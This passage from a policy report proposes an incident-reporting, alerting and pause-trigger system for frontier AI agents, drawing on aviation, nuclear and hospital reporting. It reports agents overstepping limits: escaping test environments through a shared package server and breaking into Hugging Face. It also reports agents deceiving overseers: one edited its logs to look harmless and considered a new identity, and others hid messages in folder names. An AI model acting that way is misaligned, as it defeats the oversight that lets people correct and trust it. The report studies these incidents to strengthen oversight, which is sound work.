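| Would they try? | Most of the evidence: on hard tasks agents routinely overreached or deceived | The incentives in companies' training methods; experiments with models |
| Could it succeed? | Ordinary monitoring could have caught all 44 | Companies' descriptions of their monitoring; tests of how readable models' reasoning is |

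METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. On motive, it found that agents often misbehaved to finish a task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The incidents showed that agents would break rules, and the tests showed that they were not yet good enough at hiding to keep a large operation going. METR's reassurance therefore depended mostly on the tests. In October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, again mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A conclusion that depends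 on limited abilities may not hold for a more capable model.

The companies had some control over what the public saw. They could not veto the May report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they approved which of their non-public facts could appear, and any company could have withdrawn without explanation before giving that approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask permission. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its choices. Anthropic had more control over the October review, which it could have blocked or redacted, but it made no redactions.

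METR forecast that rogue deployments would become harder to stop in the coming months, and relevant incidents soon followed. OpenAI's agents began using the German wiki in May. According to Transformer, after somebody pointed out the malware an agent was pushing in the British government's summer tests, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. That incident would probably score higher for deception than most of METR's 44 cases. Those 44 also amount to less than half a percent of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were later investigating. OpenAI expected its review to take months, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*.

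METR's forecast was about right, and the estimate was out of date within weeks. METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Because the field moves so fast, the exercise probably needs to be repeated at least twice a year to be useful.

### Stating the estimate

The table of invented precursors gave an estimate of 1.1%, or 4.4% after allowing for unreported events. A central body that published "4.4%" would be claiming to know far more than it did. Suppose its analysts thought that each estimated chance of escalation could be ten times too high or too low, and that staff had reported between 15% and 40% of such events.

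- At the low end, the sum is 0.00111 ÷ 0.40 = 0.0028, or about 0.3%.
- At the high end, it is 0.111 ÷ 0.15 = 0.74 expected catastrophes. A sum that large no longer works as a probability. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.74), or about 52%.

A range from 0.3% to 52% is informative, though it will invite ridicule and some officials would rather publish nothing. The body can identify the sources of the range's width and work on the largest. If 1,000 replays of the break-in produced no catastrophe, the upper value for that event would fall from 0.1 to 0.003, and the top of the range would fall from 52% to about 9%. Most of the remaining width would come from the first precursor, the agent that reached the internet and stopped, so the analysts would know to replay that event next.

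Bands can express the same uncertainty with less false precision. When the NRC relies on its inspectors' ratings, it publishes only a colour, and each of the middle colours covers a tenfold range. White, for example, means between one in a million and one in 100,000. An AI body could rank its precursors in tenfold bands and publish a total only once a year, with the assumptions beside it. A statement for the invented year might read like this:

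The central body's best estimate is that the past year's escapes had a 4% chance of leading to a catastrophe, defined as more than 100 deaths, with a range of 0.3% to 52%. The estimate assumes that unreported escapes were as dangerous as reported ones. It covers only known kinds of failure, and the analysts could not match five of the year's reports to any of them. It does not apply to models released after 31 December.

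The last sentence matters because people will read an estimate about the past year as a forecast. To make a forecast from it, the analysts have to say how much activity they expect. If runs of the dangerous kind tripled and nothing else changed, 4.4% would become about 13%. Better controls would lower that figure, and more capable agents would raise it. The body should state its assumption about each separately, so that a reader who disagrees with one can recalculate the forecast.

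The body should also list beforehand the findings that would make it revise the figure. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away whatever arrives. For the invented year, these might be:

- an audit that puts the reporting probability outside the range of 15% to 40%
- a single new event with a chance of escalation above 0.01
- a replay in which agents go further than the analysts had assumed
- a new model that does markedly better in tests of stealth or long-term planning
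- the discovery of a serious event from an earlier year

The NRC took the lack of any rising trend between 2015 and 2024 as a sign that plants were managing their risks effectively. That may be correct, but there were only two important precursors in the whole decade, so a statistical test could hardly have detected a trend if there had been one. A central body that reports "no significant increase" should also state how large an increase its data could have revealed.

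A report that estimates this risk should also name everyone who could have changed its text. In its reports, METR briefly states whether a company removed anything important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a low estimate reflects few dangerous events or a company's objections.

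## Acting on the findings and testing whether the system works

An estimate of risk protects people only if someone changes a test, a product or a rule in response, and the body that collects the reports often can't make that change itself. NASA's ASRS, for example, cannot order an airport to repaint a taxiway. Connell said in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* that her staff "stay away from enforcement or corrective action or follow-up". They pass the information to people who can act on it and rely on those people to cooperate.

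### Alerts and bulletins

When a report describes a hazard, NASA's analysts can send an Alert Bulletin or, if the matter is less urgent, a For Your Information notice. Both go to an organisation that could fix the problem, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA. NASA also discusses the most important hazards with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

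The replies to three notices from 2023 show what an alert can achieve. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it nearer the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. The FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and expected to correct them by October. In the third, the FAA replied that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions and that the airport was working with its controllers. NASA picked these as successes, but nobody reports whether pilots stopped making the mistakes.

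Between 1999 and 2006 NASA sent 1,816 alerts and notices, and recipients answered only 24% to 36% of them each year. Some recipients who didn't reply may have fixed the problem, but ASRS had no way of knowing.

An AI body should therefore require an answer to each alert. *Safe in their hands* (2008) describes a system in England's health service in which each organisation named an officer who had to acknowledge every safety alert, state whether action was under way and confirm when it was complete. An AI alert could go to the named engineer at each developer, asking whether the company has the same setup, whether it has searched its logs for the failure, and what it has changed. The first answer should come the same day. Outsiders at risk, such as a company whose servers the agents are probing, need the warning too, even if they don't belong to a reporting scheme.

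Less urgent lessons can go into a bulletin. NASA has published one, CALLBACK, every month since 1979, and anybody can read it. An issue usually covers one theme, such as icing or time pressure, and prints excerpts from pilots' reports with commentary. Part of its appeal is that pilots can recognise their own habits in somebody else's mistake, which they couldn't do from a table of statistics.

An AI bulletin could devote an issue to shared credentials, with engineers' accounts of how a test environment came to use one password for hundreds of agents and a few checks for readers to make in their own test environments. There are so few frontier developers that readers might identify the source, so the editor would have to wait for accounts from several companies or remove most of the detail. Accascina, writing in CircleID, wants such lessons open to everyone, because many people develop AI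 outside any membership group and will otherwise repeat mistakes that members already understand.

### Turning a lesson into a test

Reports can also change the rules. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. In AI, the nearest equivalent would often be a new test. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a standards body could write an evaluation with an impossible task, a shared package server and notes left by other agents. Developers could then run it before using a new model internally.

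One clean test run is weak evidence that a fix worked. Wei and Heim point out that developers can patch a security flaw in software, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model. In an invented example, an agent took the forbidden route in 0.4% of runs before the fix. If the fix did nothing, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of 100 clean runs in a row. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 750 runs, all clean, to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, and about 7,500 to show that it has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

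Developers might also train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident. The standards body should keep some versions private and change the surface details often, so that a model can't pass by recognising the package server.

### Triggers for inspection or a pause

In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI twice let testing continue after its agents had got past their limits. People make better decisions about when to stop if they make them before a deadline is at stake. The example triggers below use the 0-to-4 scale for loss of control.

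| Trigger | What follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Two events scoring 2 or more involve the same test environment within 60 days | The developer stops tests in that environment | Someone outside the team has checked the fix |
| An agent acts on outside systems without permission (3) | The developer stops tests with that setup, saves the logs and tells the people affected | The repaired setup passes enough reruns |
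| An agent also hides what it did (4) | Outside investigators get access, and the model loses its internet connection | The investigators report |
| A failure returns after the developer confirmed a fix | Inspectors examine how the company checks its repairs | The company has rechecked its other recent fixes |

The first trigger would have stopped OpenAI's tests on 27 June because agents had escaped through the same package server 32 days earlier. The tests would then have stopped 11 days before the escape that led to Hugging Face. But this would have worked only if the team that knew about the May escape had recorded it where the June responders could see it.

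A trigger also needs somebody with the power to act on it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human oversight can exist on paper while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to use it. They recommend explicit criteria for escalation. The on-call engineer should be able to stop a test without asking the executive who wants the result. A central body without enforcement powers could tell a developer that a trigger had been met, but only a regulator or a binding agreement could enforce the pause.

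A particular kind of event should trigger the pause, rather than the number of reports, because counts vary by chance. If a developer reports four escapes a month on average, it will report eight or more in about one month in twenty even if its agents don't change. Worse, staff who know that the eighth report will stop their project have a reason not to send it. An unusual count should instead lead an analyst to ask questions.

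Developers will object that pauses are expensive, and people would soon stop taking a trigger seriously if it caused a pause every week. Before adopting a trigger, developers can apply it to the past year's incidents and count the pauses it would have caused. If it would have caused 50, its wording probably needs to change, though the tests may need to change instead.

### Lessons that could teach misuse

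A published account detailed enough to help engineers fix a flaw may also help criminals exploit it. Wei and Heim distinguish safety hazards, which people need to share in order to learn, from security vulnerabilities, which are risky to share. One AI incident can involve both. For example, the finding that agents with impossible tasks will attack the package server is a safety lesson, while the unpatched flaw they used is a vulnerability. AI agents might also read published accounts, since many can search the web. A public explanation of how agents hid messages in folder names could lead other agents to try it.

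Staged release gives each group the detail it can use, when it can use it. The timings below are illustrative.

| Who | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| The maker of the flawed software and anyone under attack | Everything technical | Same day |
| Named engineers at frontier developers | The conditions for the failure, how to look for it and a temporary defence, without attack code | Same day |
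| Other companies that run similar agents | The same, with the permanent fix if there is one | After a patch, or 30 days at most |
| The public | What happened and how to prevent it, without working steps | Within 90 days |

The fixed limits matter because some failures will never have a patch. If the body waited until nobody could misuse a lesson about models deceiving their monitors, it might never share it. Staging also leaves a smaller company exposed for up to a month to a problem its larger rivals already know about. A short delay is easier to defend for a software flaw, which criminals can use immediately, than for a badly designed test.

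Companies will sometimes ask for longer delays. Accascina suggests that exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. A panel with nobody from that company could decide. One way to settle a dispute would be to give a security tester only the draft and a capable AI model. If she can reproduce the attack, the editors should cut more from the draft.

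### Whether reporting made flying safer

Flying has become much safer since ASRS opened in 1976. NASA credits the system with a role in several improvements, including the training method that teaches crews to work as a team, the sterile cockpit rule and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. These plausibly saved lives, but other changes could also explain the fall in accident rates. Over the same decades, airlines bought more reliable aircraft and trained crews in better simulators, and independent investigators examined crashes. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

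ASRS covered the whole United States from its first day, so there is no group of American pilots without it to serve as a comparison. Britain started a similar system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. Researchers could check whether accidents fell faster after each start date, but it would be hard to isolate the effect of the reporting systems. Airlines around the world fly the same aircraft and can read the same American bulletins, and a country that sets up a reporting system is probably making other safety improvements too. The strongest evidence for ASRS comes from single repairs, such as the painted X in Los Angeles.

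Kesari's research on data breaches has a better design, because he could compare American states with different laws. Some states excused firms from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and firms used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim report that consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. This supports compulsory reporting and careful drafting of the law more than it supports a confidential system like ASRS. A similar comparison between California and other states would show little about frontier AI, since a developer probably runs the same tests regardless of the laws in its customers' states.

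### Millions of reports in health care

England and Wales set up the National Reporting and Learning System for health care in 2003, modeled partly on aviation. It grew to more than 18 million reports, according to *Learning from diagnostic errors to improve patient safety*.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined almost 5.9 million reports from 148 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. They correlated the number of reports per 100 admissions in 2011 with other measures. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

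| Compared with the reporting rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deaths, relative to the number expected | −0.01 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
| Staff said the trust encouraged reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff heard about incidents in the trust | 0.23 |
| Staff heard what had changed after reports | 0.20 |
| Staff thought the trust punished people involved | −0.18 |

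The first three are too small to distinguish from chance. Hospitals with many reports were neither safer nor more dangerous than others by these measures, and reporting seems to have depended more on how managers treated staff than on how many incidents staff saw. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate, as England's regulator was then doing.

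The study's correlations are all weak, and data from one year can't show whether hospitals that learnt from their reports became safer later. The death rate is a crude measure that only loosely follows avoidable deaths. The paper's summary links more reports to fewer legal claims, but its figures for total reports show no statistically reliable connection.

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published from 1999 to early 2014. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and the other 35 examined what happened after people reported. Hospitals often changed their procedures. At one hospital, a second person began checking medicines before they left the pharmacy, and errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. The review found little evidence that patients did better overall, or that managers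 changed the underlying conditions that led to mistakes.

Most of the studies described improvements in one department or organisation, often without any comparison. Seventeen did not clearly define the events they counted. At the Johns Hopkins Hospital, 25 of 29 improvements prompted by staff reports were still in place when researchers checked, but other safety projects had run at the same time. A secure hospital in Wales counted a fall in reported violence as success, although staff might simply have reported less of it. The reviewers chose studies for relevance and did not grade their quality. These studies are too weak to show that reporting failed, but it is significant that so few hospitals had measured the benefit after 15 years.

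Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that hospitals copied aviation's forms and databases but not its investigators. When an airline receives a report, a team that is independent of line managers and reports to the board runs an inquiry, and managers then have to account for the improvements. In healthcare, Macrae writes, "We collect too much and do too little." Patients' falls made up about a fifth of 1.7 million reports in England's national system. He suggests that hospitals could record common falls in some other way and keep the reporting system for serious or surprising events.

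Kaveh Shojania, a doctor who studies patient safety, told AHRQ, the American agency for health care research, that doctors almost never file reports and that staff tend to report the wrong kinds of event. *Adverse-event-reporting practices by US hospitals* (Farley, Haviland and colleagues, 2008), a survey to which risk managers from 1,652 hospitals replied, supports the first point. More than 80% of those managers received few or no reports from doctors, and only one in five hospitals issued a report within two weeks of an incident, according to American Medical News (2009). The survey measured what managers believed about their own systems at one moment, not safety.

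*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae from researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care, agrees that aiming for ever more reports is a mistake but maintains that analysts can learn from the narratives. They probably can, but hospitals still have to act on the lessons. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports came with a written recommendation for preventing a repeat.

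Macrae also advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended a national investigator for England, so he has a stake in that remedy. England now has one. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), led by Penny Dash, covered it and five other organisations. The review found "considerable resources deployed, but relatively small improvements", as quoted in Clinical Services Journal's *Do we need to review our approach to patient safety*. Dash was judging the whole safety system, so the small improvements can't be blamed on reporting alone, though they do show that having an investigator isn't a complete cure.

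Lessons can be applied quickly in AI, as in aviation. A corrected chart reaches every pilot, and a developer can change a test environment for every later run in an afternoon, whereas in medicine thousands of separate wards have to be persuaded. But AI's incident data currently looks more like health care's. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that those responsible had publicly responded to only 5.8% of new incidents since the editors began recording responses in 2023. It contrasts this with a fatal crash involving an autonomous vehicle, where Macrae could identify 24 separate sources of risk from the official investigators' published findings. One good investigation taught more than hundreds of press reports, which is a strong reason to fund investigators first.

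### Tests a reviewer can run

A reviewer who works for neither the central body nor a developer can test each stage of the system separately.

The most direct test is to plant events. With the agreement of a few senior people, the reviewer stages harmless escapes in a developer's test environments. Suppose she plants 20, staff or monitors notice 14, and the central body receives reports of seven. Then 70% of the planted events were detected, 50% of the detected events were reported, and 35% of all planted events were both detected and reported. With only 20 events, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 15% to 59%, so she would need to plant around 90 to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

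Staff should be told that drills happen, but not when, so that they don't feel tricked. Some will then report more freely because the event might be a drill, so the measured reporting rate is probably an upper limit on the real one. The reviewer can also test the central body by sending it invented reports, some of them false and some with a detail that would identify the writer. She would measure how quickly an analyst responds and check whether the identifying detail appears in the public version. Analysts must remove planted events from the statistics afterwards.

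The ratio of near misses to harms partly reflects people's reporting habits. In the English hospital data, about 70% of reports involved no harm and 0.9% involved severe harm or death. If an AI body's near-miss reports halve while reports of harm stay level, either people have stopped reporting minor incidents or the controls are stopping fewer incidents before they cause harm. Auditors can check the logs to find out which. The ratio doesn't work as a safety score, because a company can improve it by reporting more trivial incidents.

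The sources of reports need a similar check. Commercial pilots sent 53% of the 8,846 reports that ASRS received in February 2026, and controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each. An AI reporting body could publish the shares from infrastructure engineers, researchers, companies and outsiders. The reviewer should also confidentially compare each company's share of reports with its share of agent runs.

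Time to feedback includes at least how long a reporter waits for a reply and how long other people at risk wait for a warning. In 2012, NASA's analysts typically read a report within 1.14 days, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. For AI, the reviewer should look at the slowest tenth of cases as well as the average, since a single warning that takes three weeks could be an important one.

The reviewer should distinguish between repairs that a company has promised, repairs it says it has finished and repairs that someone else has checked, as GovAI's recommendation on repair plans implies. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, publishes a status for each of its recommendations. "Closed – Acceptable Action", for example, means that the recipient has reported finishing work that meets the recommendation. *Mental health inpatient settings*, a report by England's health investigator,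 HSSIB, gives the planned action and a date for each recommendation. If an alert goes to six developers, four say they have fixed the problem and three pass a rerun of the test, the published figure should be three out of six.

Raw totals mislead here as well. The patient charity AvMA reports that cases of English health bodies failing to comply with safety alerts fell from 2,124 in 2010 to 141 in 2014, but it also notes that the authorities had issued fewer alerts. The share of alerts carried out would have been a better measure.

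Finally, an anonymous survey reaches people who never report. Britain's health service asks staff whether they have seen an incident in the past month, whether they reported one, and what they think their employer does with reports. Suppose 300 people at a developer answer, 60 saw something on the always-reportable list, and 18 of them reported it. That suggests a reporting probability of about 30%, which the reviewer can compare with the reporting rate for the planted events. The estimate could be wrong because several people may have seen the same event and the most frightened may not answer. The survey should run outside the company's own systems, and nobody should publish results for a team as small as five.

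### Signs of failure and what to do

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from one company | Far fewer reports than its activity predicts | Audit its logs and survey its staff |
| Floods of trivial reports | A growing backlog, mostly scoring 0 or 1 | Move common events to a monthly tally and read a sample |
| Reports written for lawyers | Vague wording, no account of decisions, arrival on the last permitted day | Have an engineer call; give legal protection only to complete reports |
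| Counts used as targets | Bonuses or rankings tied to totals; jumps at the end of a quarter | Stop ranking companies; judge them by audits and repairs |
| Leaks | Details in the press or a lawsuit that only the body held | Warn the reporters, close the breached route, bring in outside investigators |
| Lessons with no owner | Unanswered alerts and repeated failures | Name a person and a date for each repair; publish overdue ones |

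A lack of reported escapes is more suspicious the more runs a company has done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other developers report two escapes per million runs. A company with a million runs would have about a 14% chance of reporting none by luck. With five million runs, the chance would be about one in 22,000, and the reviewer should want an explanation. There may be a good one, such as the company giving its agents no internet access. If the audit finds unreported escapes, the staff survey should show whether people failed to notice them or were afraid to report them.

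Reports written for lawyers are harder to fix, because the lawyers' job is usually to protect the company. Wei and Heim report that when American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and answered the regulator in confusing language. One company later recalled cars for a problem it had denied. Clearer rules help with compulsory reports, but for voluntary ones the central body should ask for an unedited account from the engineer who was there. That depends on effective legal protection.

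The number of reports can become a target without anyone intending it. If a minister praises a rise in reports, or a company sets a goal for its teams, people may start filing whatever is easiest to file. Macrae notes that using reports to judge performance creates pressure to game them. The reviewer's own measures can be gamed too. If a developer's standing depended on its score for planted events, it would put its effort into spotting drills, so the reviewer should vary the method each year.

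The body should respond fastest to a leak, since an exposed reporter may lose her job within days. It should tell her before it tells the press and help her find a lawyer. It should also publish what went wrong, even though it will probably receive fewer reports afterward. If it hides the leak and staff learn of it later, they will have reason to doubt its other promises.
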